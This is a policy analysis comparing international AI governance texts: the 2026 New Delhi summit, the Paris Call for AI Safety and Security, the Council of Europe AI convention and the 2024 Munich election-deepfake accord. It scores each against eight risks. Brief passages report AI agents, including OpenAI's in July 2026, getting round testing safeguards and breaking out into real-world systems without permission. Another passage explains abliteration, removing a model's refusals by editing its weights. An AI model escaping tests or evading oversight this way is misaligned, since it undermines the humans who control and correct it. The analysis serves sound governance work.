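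Neither commitment calls for companies to look for dangerous capabilities or hold back a model. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes them as a retreat from the Seoul commitments, which called for both. The comparison fairly reflects the summit's priorities, but the minister's announcement did not withdraw the Seoul promises, which some companies had never kept anyway.

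IAPS also contrasts the governments' declaration, which does not mention frontier AI, with forecasts from the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the New Delhi summit that early forms of superintelligence might be "a couple of years away", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that human-level general AI could arrive within five years.

### Scores for Paris and New Delhi

| Risk | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration |
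| --- | --- | --- |
| Election interference and disinformation | 1 | 0 |
| Discrimination and other rights harms | 1 | 0 |
| Job loss and concentrated economic power | 2 | 0 |
| Environmental harm | 2 | 1 |
| Cyber misuse | 0 | 0 |
| CBRN misuse | 0 | 0 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| Military use | 0 | 0 |
| *Signatories* | *58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission* | *90 countries, the EU and a UN agency* |

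A stricter scorer would give the Paris statement a 1 rather than a 2 for jobs and economic power. The danger it names is market concentration, but its definite step, the observatories, is for studying AI's good and bad effects on work. New Delhi gets a 1 for environmental harm because the signatories name the strain on resources but leave the practical steps to separate guidance. The two company commitments, as Vaishnaw read them out, would score 0 on every risk.

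After frontier risks disappeared from the summit texts, the Paris text covered jobs and the environment more than the Bletchley Declaration had. Its scores for disinformation and discrimination were the same as Bletchley's, at 1 each, and in the New Delhi text both fell to 0. The space mostly went to access, adoption and growth, which are benefits to spread rather than harms to prevent. Two texts with different hosts cannot settle whether attention to frontier risks had crowded out everyday harms at Bletchley, but they are evidence against the view that present dangers automatically get more attention when governments stop discussing future ones.

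### Who liked the change and who did not

Safety researchers were unhappy with the Paris summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", and that discussion of current harms was also notably muted. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the summit statement, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS.

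The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AFP that the New Delhi summit's commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them to make binding ones. But he also said that governments were letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being, which he called "a total dereliction of duty" (NDTV, *AI arms race is Russian roulette with humanity, warns top researcher*).

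People who worry mainly about present harms were also dissatisfied. Amba Kak of AI Now called the New Delhi text "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved of it. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty International said the summit had secured no concrete commitments to stop destructive practices such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, adds that nobody has a way to track whether the voluntary commitments have any effect.

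The Indian hosts focused instead on access to AI. Daily Excelsior's *86 Nations, Two Int'l Organisations Sign AI Impact Summit Declaration* quotes Vaishnaw as saying the aim was to democratise AI resources so that the technology could reach everyone in society. Brookings says the shift reflects what much of the world wants. Many countries fear that cost, regulation or systems built for other people's needs will shut them out of AI. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) found that the Indian agenda was aimed more at the public interest than those of earlier summits.

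This is a good argument for adding access to the agenda but a weaker one for removing the risks, because a country that imports its AI is no less exposed to faked recordings or AI-assisted cyberattacks than the country that built it. A better defence of the omission is practical. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted more work on extreme risks but advised against steering the Indian summit back towards them, because he thought a meeting that tried to cover inclusion, growth and catastrophe together would produce watered-down results on all three. He preferred separate talks on safety and security among the countries leading in AI.

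### Geneva in 2027

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits, but the series has continued. Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is leading preparations, and consultations with governments, companies, researchers and civil society will take place in the months before the summit.

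The Swiss plans use the word "safe" again, but ministers have so far mentioned only near-term risks. In July 2026 Albert Rösti, whose department is leading the preparations, spoke for about forty countries at a UN meeting in Geneva. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wants the summit to address developing countries' part in AI, which would continue India's main theme. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), announced in August, mentions neither misuse nor loss of control, but the organisers have left room on the agenda for new developments. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

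## The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on advanced AI at the Élysée Palace in Paris. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Governments and companies there signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary joint declaration that the Dutch government files as a diplomatic statement.

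Macron had also hosted the February 2025 summit, whose statement omitted cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control. The Paris Call is about little else.

### The G7 lunch and the September appeal

The Paris Call cites earlier efforts including the Seoul company commitments, a September 2026 UN Security Council meeting on AI, a G7 meeting, and an appeal by national leaders.

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, in June 2026 and discussed the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI at a working lunch on the last day. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and six smaller developers were due to attend. The week before, an American government order had barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had withdrawn them from everyone. This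 gave other governments a new reason to worry about access as well as safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* says the AI talks centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders also adopted a declaration on making the internet safer for children.

The appeal is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published on 21 September. Its first signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They pointed to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, as OpenAI agents had done in July. They wanted:

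- companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks;
- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise;
- UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

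The Paris Call is weaker than the September appeal on each point. It makes outside testing conditional, describes incident sharing as valuable and does not mention a new institution. The wording may be softer because Macron needed companies to sign, whereas the September leaders were making demands of them. France was not among the first signatories of the September appeal, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted.

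### Common evaluation of frontier models

The signatories' first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to the full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the framework will focus on dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". "Loss of control" is plainer than Bletchley's "issues of control", though the Seoul ministers described in more detail how a model might evade oversight.

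The signatories want a common framework, with shared technical standards and tools, so that different institutes' test results are comparable. They expect the existing international network of AI institutes to help. Without a common framework, two institutes might test the same model on the same hacking task, but one might give it a single try and the other a hundred. The second would probably report a more dangerous model, and a government reading both reports could not tell whether the institutes disagreed about the model or had only used different methods.

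They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The qualifier is reasonable because some information, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, should not be published. But each signatory decides what is sensitive, so a company could withhold its most alarming results and publish the reassuring ones. The repository "could encompass" stress-test results and methods for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but it doesn't have to include them. The text sets no date for the framework or the repository and puts nobody in charge of either.

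### What governments and developers are responsible for

The second commitment begins with the strongest language in the declaration, committing all signatories to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on what standards exist, and a developer in a country without any has nothing to comply with. The text does not specify which country's authorities count when a company builds a model in one country and sells it in another.

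Governments recognise a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they do not promise to pass such laws.

The developers' promises are more specific, but most have a qualifier or a weak verb.

| What developers say they will do | Qualifying words | What a developer could avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support evaluation by qualified outsiders | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Outside testing of any model that it considers low-risk |
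| Support evaluation by qualified outsiders | "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | Giving evaluators more access than they already have |
| Build mechanisms to shut models down | "within their control" | Responsibility for copies that other people run |
| Address the removal of safeguards | "acknowledge" the risk and its importance | Any particular action |
| Set up clear governance with independent oversight | "working on" | Having it in place by any given date |

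The promise to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks has no such escape clause, but it does not specify who should receive the information or when. A developer could keep the promise by publishing the details before release or by giving one regulator a general description afterwards.

The shutdown promise is the most concrete. It applies during training and internal use as well as after release, which matters because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. However, the developers promise only to have the means of stopping a model, not to use them under any defined condition. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments, which did include such a condition, tied to each company's own thresholds, but it contains no thresholds itself.

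"Within their control" also excludes most copies of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot switch off a copy that a user has downloaded. Users can also edit the parameters so that the model stops refusing dangerous requests, a technique called abliteration. The signatories acknowledge this danger but also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral releases open-weight models and Hugging Face hosts them, so some signatories would probably have refused a firmer promise.

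### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The third commitment is to share information and give early warning. If a model under test broke into a hospital's computers, for example, its developer could tell the government, which could warn other governments and developers before their own models did the same. This works only if everyone agrees on what counts as a serious incident, so the signatories want to align how they classify incidents. They specifically mention "serious cyber and AI control incidents", along with other early signs of serious harm.

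The wording is much weaker than the heading suggests. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. A company could keep an incident quiet and still claim to be following this wording.

Governments make a firmer promise to whistleblowers, committing to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns without fear of legal or professional retaliation. The concerns must rest on "reasonable grounds", which rules out baseless accusations, and must be about "systemic risks". The text does not define systemic risk, so a government could use this condition to turn away an engineer who had found that a hiring model was biased.

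Only governments make this promise, and the United States did not sign, so employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in America gain no official channel. For protection inside the company, they have only the developers' recognition that reporting lines that protect internal researchers are important.

### What the text leaves out

The Paris Call does not cover elections, disinformation, discrimination, job loss, concentrated economic power, environmental harm or military use. It is narrower than the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions bias and deceptive content.

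The Paris Call is limited to dangers from the most capable models, but these include current as well as long-term risks. AI-assisted cyberattacks were already causing harm by November 2026, and the signatories' interest in "AI control incidents" followed a real incident.

France also addressed a near-term harm that week, in a separate declaration on protecting children from AI. Dozens of countries signed it on 10 November, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Far more governments signed this declaration than the Paris Call, including the United Arab Emirates, which is not on the Paris Call's list.

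### Who signed

The two official lists differ. The first, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation LawZero. It notes that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list of 10 November has three more governments and one fewer company:

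- **Governments (9):** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies (9):** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The missing company is Sakana AI of Japan. The Dutch page gives no reason, so this could be a withdrawal or a clerical slip.

Another difference is the word "verification", which the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the areas that urgently need results and the Canadian version leaves out. The word is in the introduction and creates no duty, but the most obvious gap in the rest of the text is verification, meaning checks on whether others are keeping their promises.

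The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Stanciuc reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. The first Paris list included eight of the nine companies whose heads were due at the Evian lunch, all but Google DeepMind. Of the 20 countries behind the September appeal, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on the Dutch list. The other 15 include Germany, Australia and Singapore.

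Britain's signature makes its stated reason for rejecting the February 2025 statement more credible, because the Paris Call, which has the same host, does address security. Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

### Whether the promises have any force

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared risk limits. Such a limit might bar anyone from releasing a model that can copy itself to outside servers and resist removal. Without one, two companies could find the same ability in their models, make opposite decisions about release, and both claim to have kept their word. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce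 the commitments.

In *Who Can Say No?*, published the month before the Paris Call, McKee (2026) argues that control of AI depends on people who can spot serious trouble, object to a decision, halt the system and roll it back, and who face consequences for not acting. To check that such control exists, outsiders need a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested. The Paris Call promises a stop but doesn't require anyone to test it, and it contains no named person, date or number. A signatory could fix much of this alone by publishing who can halt a training run and when that person last practised doing so.

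Macron justified the text by saying that AI was advancing rapidly and posed "real risks to our collective security". He said the participants had made commitments on independent and public evaluation, sharing alerts and making developers responsible. He lists the subjects fairly but leaves out the qualifiers. The declaration itself argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, and that safety is a foundation for wider adoption of AI.

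CeSIA has the better argument about the current text. The signatories' best reply is that a common framework needs a starting point, and that leading developers have now accepted in writing that loss of control is a risk they must manage alongside governments. That acceptance will matter more if the framework appears and includes limits and dates.

Some signatories apparently want more than the Call contains. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in early December. Google's absence from the Paris list is therefore only weak evidence that it opposes limits.

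### Scores on the eight risks

| Risk | Score | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Election interference and disinformation | 0 | Absent |
| Discrimination and other rights harms | 0 | Absent |
| Job loss and concentrated economic power | 0 | Absent |
| Environmental harm | 0 | Absent |
| Cyber misuse | 2 | Common evaluation; incident reporting |
| CBRN misuse | 2 | Common evaluation |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 2 | Common evaluation; shutdown mechanisms; incident reporting |
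| Military use | 0 | Absent |

The clause on strict compliance under national oversight comes closest to a 3. It falls short because the power to inspect or fine developers would have to come from national law, and the declaration does not require governments to create that power. The three 2s match Bletchley's even though the Paris Call goes further on loss of control, because a 2 covers both a general plan for research and a promise to build an off switch.

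## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Paris Call relies on national law for any enforcement. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would require the states that join it to have such laws, or other measures that serve the same purpose. But it covers almost entirely different dangers, mainly those AI poses to people's rights, democratic institutions and the courts.

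The Council of Europe's member states negotiated the convention with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. They chose a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves states to decide how to apply them. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) traces this choice to a 2020 study by a Council of Europe committee. The committee thought that detailed rules might be premature or obstruct innovation, and that more states would join a looser treaty.

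Stoyanova also compared the published drafts and found that the negotiators lowered the level of protection over time. It is hard to know who wanted this, because the drafting group met in private. The Icelandic politician Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2024), she complained that the group settled some of the main compromises too late for meaningful debate.

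### Purpose and the harms behind it

The treaty is meant to keep activities involving AI systems "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with it is the best guide to what the drafters meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights. For instance, a ban on ethnic discrimination in hiring already applies whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant, and a state that joins the treaty must make sure the ban works in both cases.

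The harms the drafters listed are discrimination, gender inequality, undermined democratic processes, damage to human dignity and autonomy, and states' use of AI for repression. The preamble gives arbitrary surveillance and censorship as examples of repression. The explanatory report also lists uses of AI that could affect rights, including decisions on welfare benefits, credit, recruitment, asylum and policing.

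All of these are near-term risks. The drafters named the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiations, but the treaty's articles do not single out frontier models as the declaration does.

### Democratic processes and the other principles

Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state can rely on laws it already has. The drafters also accepted administrative guidance and other non-binding measures. A state with good anti-discrimination and privacy laws might therefore join without passing any new ones.

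Under Article 5, states must have measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including independent courts. The measures must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their "ability to freely form opinions". The words "seek to" make this a duty to try, so a government that made a serious effort to stop faked recordings of candidates but failed would probably not have broken Article 5.

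Ævarsdóttir's committee proposed adding "free and fair elections" to Article 5, but the final article does not mention elections. The Council of Europe's explanatory report partly makes up for this by mentioning free elections, AI-generated disinformation and cybersecurity against foreign interference in voting. It also states that Article 5 does not change existing standards on free expression, including those for political advertising.

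Chapter III contains seven principles, some much firmer than others.

| Principle | What a state must do |
| --- | --- |
| Dignity and autonomy | Have measures to respect both |
| Transparency and oversight | Have requirements suited to the risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content |
| Accountability | Make sure that someone answers for harm to rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Equality | Uphold bans on discrimination and work to overcome inequalities |
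| Privacy | Protect personal data, with effective safeguards |
| Reliability | Promote it "as appropriate", for example through quality and security requirements |
| Safe innovation | Enable supervised testing "as appropriate"; this is a request rather than a duty |

The transparency principle makes Article 5 somewhat more concrete. A state could require companies to label AI-generated recordings or to watermark them by embedding a signature that software can recognise. The drafters added that this depends on the techniques being available and proven to work.

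The equality principle requires more than equal treatment. If a company trains a hiring program on its past recruits, most of whom were men, the program might rank women lower even if nobody told it to consider sex. The drafters wanted states to look for bias at each stage, from the developers' assumptions and the training data to the recruiter who accepts the program's ranking without question. States also undertake to have measures for overcoming older inequalities, such as those that led the company to hire mostly men.

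### Remedies

Chapter IV is about what happens after something goes wrong. If a welfare office used AI to refuse someone's claim, the procedure would work roughly like this:

1. The office documents how the system works and how it uses it, and gives the information to the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, to the claimant.
2. The information is detailed enough for the claimant to contest the decision and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself.
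3. The claimant can complain to a competent authority.

The convention's remedies apply only to systems that can "significantly affect" human rights, and the right to contest a decision applies only if AI made it or "substantially informed" it. Each state decides what those words mean. If an official glanced at an AI-generated score but rejected a claim for other reasons, the state could conclude that the claimant had no right under the treaty to contest the decision.

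Article 15 adds procedural safeguards. States must also try to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human, as with a chatbot on a government website. Ævarsdóttir's committee wanted the article to mention human review of decisions. The treaty does not mention it, but the explanatory report gives it as an example of a safeguard.

### Managing risk and banning uses

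Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of how severe and likely the harm is, and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, states must require testing before a system's first use and again after any significant change. For example, a police force that bought facial recognition software might have to test the software's error rates for different ethnic groups before using it, keep checking them during use, and test again after a major update.

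States must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty itself does not ban any uses. Each state decides which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them, although the Council of Europe's summary of the treaty calls these "red lines". One government could ban live facial recognition in public places and another could allow it after considering a ban, and both would have complied. Ævarsdóttir's committee had proposed a stronger clause requiring states to set up a mechanism for imposing bans or limits.

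### Who checks that states comply

Each state must have at least one body that independently oversees compliance at home and has the powers and expertise to do so. Existing regulators, such as data protection authorities, can fill this role. Ævarsdóttir's committee wanted the treaty to specify powers to investigate and to act on complaints, but the states kept the wording on powers general.

A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments that have joined, oversees the treaty internationally. Each party must report to it within two years and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations are not binding and it cannot impose fines. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and any party can leave the treaty on three months' notice.

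The treaty could also influence rulings by the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces an older and stronger convention. Stoyanova notes that the court often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret that convention, and argues that the AI treaty's principles could guide the court too. For example, a judge deciding whether a government's secret scoring system violated someone's privacy might look to the principle of transparency.

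### What Article 3 leaves out

Article 3 limits all of these duties in four ways.

**National security.** States need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers systems with both security and civilian uses when they are used for purposes other than national security. For example, a state could exempt software that an intelligence agency uses to identify suspected spies, but not the same software when it is used in a shoplifting investigation.

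The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all, and the article doesn't repeat the condition about human rights law for this exemption. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, and noted that other international law still applies. Ævarsdóttir's committee wanted to delete the exemption and let states restrict the treaty only where necessary for security or defence.

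The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless people test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which the drafters said could include voluntary ones.

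The choice that states have over how to deal with companies has drawn the strongest criticism. Ævarsdóttir's committee called it a "significant loophole", since private firms develop and use much of the world's AI. The drafters replied, in effect, that every state still has a binding duty to do something, and that they expected the more cautious states to go further over time. The drafters described the legal duty fairly, but a state could claim to have fulfilled it by relying on a voluntary code for its largest AI companies.

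### How the EU and Norway used the choice

Each state has to declare which option it has chosen when it signs or ratifies. By 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed these declarations from only the EU, Norway and Ukraine.

Norway declared in a single sentence that it will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. The EU chose the same option and specified that it would do so through its AI Act and possibly other EU law. Its declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there.

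Norway's promise is broader as written because it doesn't list activities, so it could also cover a company that designs a system in Norway without selling it. The EU's promise is easier to check because a company can look up its duties in an existing law. Norway had not ratified the treaty, so its declaration was still only a statement of intent.

Ukraine chose the other option, "other appropriate measures", and did not specify the measures. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had signed without a declaration and could delay the choice until they ratified.

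### Whether the treaty reaches long-term risks

The convention's duties apply to activities "within the lifecycle" of an AI system, from design and development to retirement. The explanatory report describes this as a way to cover "not only current but future risks", which could include loss of control. If an AI system escaped human oversight and people died as a result, their right to life would be at stake, so a state could reasonably include this danger in its risk assessments under Article 16.

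The explanatory report comes closest to addressing loss of control in its comments on human oversight. It says that, where appropriate, an AI system should have operating limits that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to its human operator. This sentence is not in the treaty, and the drafters were discussing systems that make or inform decisions affecting people's rights, though the same wording could apply to a frontier model.

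The research exemption may leave a large gap, because the treaty may not apply to a frontier model in training, which is still under development and not yet available. This is an inference from the wording, and neither a court nor the Conference of the Parties has ruled on it. The gap matters because a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test in July 2026.

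The research exemption arguably leaves a smaller gap than it appears to. A test that lets agents reach other people's computers could clearly interfere with privacy, so the treaty would cover it under the exception for risky testing. The drafters also wrote that once a system is available for use, its design and development should in principle comply with the treaty. And the exemption does not affect states' duty to exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks that arise in research.

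But each of these depends on something that may not happen. A developer that wrongly believed its test was sealed off would see no potential for harm and conclude that the treaty did not apply. The duty that covers a system's earlier design and development starts only when the system is "made available for use", which the treaty does not define. A company could train a model, use it internally for a year and argue that it had never made the model available to anyone.

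The published commentary partly supports both readings. Stoyanova argues that the treaty's abstract duties are not necessarily weaker than detailed ones, because human rights law helps specify what they require. That would favour a broad reading, although her argument is about the duties in general rather than models in training. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which recommended that the EU ratify the treaty, says that both the treaty and the AI Act exclude activities exclusively for research, though it acknowledges the exception for risky tests. Ævarsdóttir's committee proposed eleven amendments, none to the research exemption, so the exemption was probably not a major concern for the treaty's critics in 2024.

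The broad reading is most convincing for future versions of familiar harms, such as a far more persuasive system for manipulating voters. It is much less convincing for a dangerous model in a company's own data centre. The treaty would cover such a model only if a state treated it as more than research, extended the duties to private companies and decided that national security was not involved.

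### Who has joined

Albania was the latest country to sign, in June 2026. In October, the convention still needed four ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states.

The EU's way of joining makes those three ratifications harder to get. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but none has signed. The European Commission reasoned that the treaty overlaps so much with the AI Act that only the EU as a whole has the power to join. The three therefore have to come from the other 19 member states. Fifteen of these have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

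The Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. If the other parties refuse, it will propose that EU countries also join individually. However, the parties will negotiate the voting rules only after the treaty enters into force, so this fallback is unlikely to help bring it into force.

Six of the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty had not signed it: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. The United States signed in September 2024, but its government has since rejected global governance of AI, which makes ratification unlikely for now. China and India took no part in the negotiations. They could join only if the treaty was in force and every party agreed to invite them.

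### Scores on the eight risks

| Risk | Score | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Election interference and disinformation | 2 | Article 5; identification of AI-generated content |
| Discrimination and other rights harms | 2 | Equality and privacy duties; remedies; risk management |
| Job loss and concentrated economic power | 1 | Employment, in the preamble |
| Environmental harm | 1 | The environment, in the preamble |
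| Cyber misuse | 0 | Absent |
| CBRN misuse | 0 | Absent |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 0 | Absent |
| Military use | 0 | Excluded |
| *Status on 23 October 2026* | | *21 signatures, one ratification, not in force* |

The treaty scores a 2 on discrimination because it leaves any penalty to national law. This is the most borderline score. A generous scorer could give it a 3, because the treaty requires effective remedies for victims, an authority they can complain to, and independent bodies to oversee compliance.

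The score of 1 for environmental harm could have been higher. Ævarsdóttir's committee proposed an article requiring measures to protect health and the environment, but the final treaty only encourages states, in the preamble, to consider them. Cyber misuse scores 0 because the security mentioned in the reliability principle is that of AI systems themselves, not protection against attacks people carry out with them.

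## Agreements on AI and election interference

The Council of Europe treaty requires states to protect democratic processes, but its articles do not mention elections, and the summit texts mostly express concern about disinformation. The most detailed international promises on AI and elections came from companies. On 16 February 2024, 20 technology firms announced a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). Seven more joined later. The European Union has gone further, with laws that carry fines.

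More than 40 countries were due to vote in 2024, and deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images) had already appeared in several campaigns. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed to fake audio of a leading Slovak candidate that circulated two days before the vote. A robocall in New Hampshire had used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to encourage people to stay at home.

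### What the Munich accord covers

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other important people in an election. It also covers such content when it gives voters false information about when, where and how they can vote.

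The 27 signatories include AI developers such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, as well as social media platforms such as Meta, TikTok, Snap and X. The Munich Security Conference also lists firms with a smaller role, including the chip designer ARM. The image generator Midjourney is not on the list.

The companies made eight commitments, which ran "through 2024".

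| Commitment | What it involves | What it leaves to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Develop technology | Support ways to identify AI-made images or prove where content came from, and work towards machine-readable marks | Which tools to build, and when marks are "appropriate" |
| Assess models | Study how people might use the company's models for election deception | Whether to publish the results |
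| Detect fakes | Seek to find deceptive content on its platforms | How hard to look, and by what method |
| Respond to fakes | Seek to "appropriately address" what it finds | Whether to remove, label or leave it |
| Cooperate | Share good practice and explore ways to share tools and warning signals | What to share |
| Be transparent | Tell the public how it deals with deceptive content | How much detail to give |
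| Consult | Keep talking to civil society groups and academics | Whether to take their advice |
| Educate | Support public awareness and resilience | What kind of programme to support |

Suppose someone used a signatory's software to fake a video of a candidate withdrawing from a race and posted it on another signatory's platform. If both companies did everything the accord describes, the software would attach a hidden mark to the video, and the platform would read the mark and tell viewers that AI had made the video. But the accord only committed the first company to work towards such marks and the second to try to detect the video and respond appropriately.

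### What the accord leaves out

The accord does not cover text, such as a chatbot's answer that gives the wrong polling date or a fabricated newspaper article. It also excludes models meant for research or mainly for business customers, a group that includes campaign consultants.

The commitments on detection and response apply only to content on the companies' own platforms that is intended for the public, so they would not have applied to the New Hampshire robocall, which reached voters by telephone. Only the commitments for companies that make AI tools, such as assessing their models, could be relevant to a call like that.

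Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center objected that the accord did not mention unsecured open-source tools, according to Governing's *Big Tech's New Rules of the Road for AI and Elections*. His objection is only partly right, because the accord covers the signatories' own "open foundational models", though it cannot cover models from companies that did not sign.

The signatories acknowledged that people can also deceive voters with ordinary editing, and that no technical method would fully solve the problem.

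### What the companies reported

A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined how the signatories had followed through. The companies had three chances to report on their progress: a letter from US senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December.

About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information. Fewer than half submitted an update to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across these three opportunities to respond, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

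The answers also varied in quality. Google told Warner that it had put €25 million into media literacy programmes and added election information panels to several services. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific steps for detecting AI-made content.

These figures measure what companies reported, which may be quite different from what they did. The Brennan Center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that the reviewers accepted the companies' claims in good faith without checking them. It also shows that 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that filed no report. A company could therefore have scored badly despite doing a great deal, or scored well by exaggerating. This was hard to avoid because the accord set no common measures of progress and gave outsiders no right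 to audit the companies. The Brennan Center recommended that signatories to any future accord pay into a shared fund for independent audits.

### After the accord lapsed

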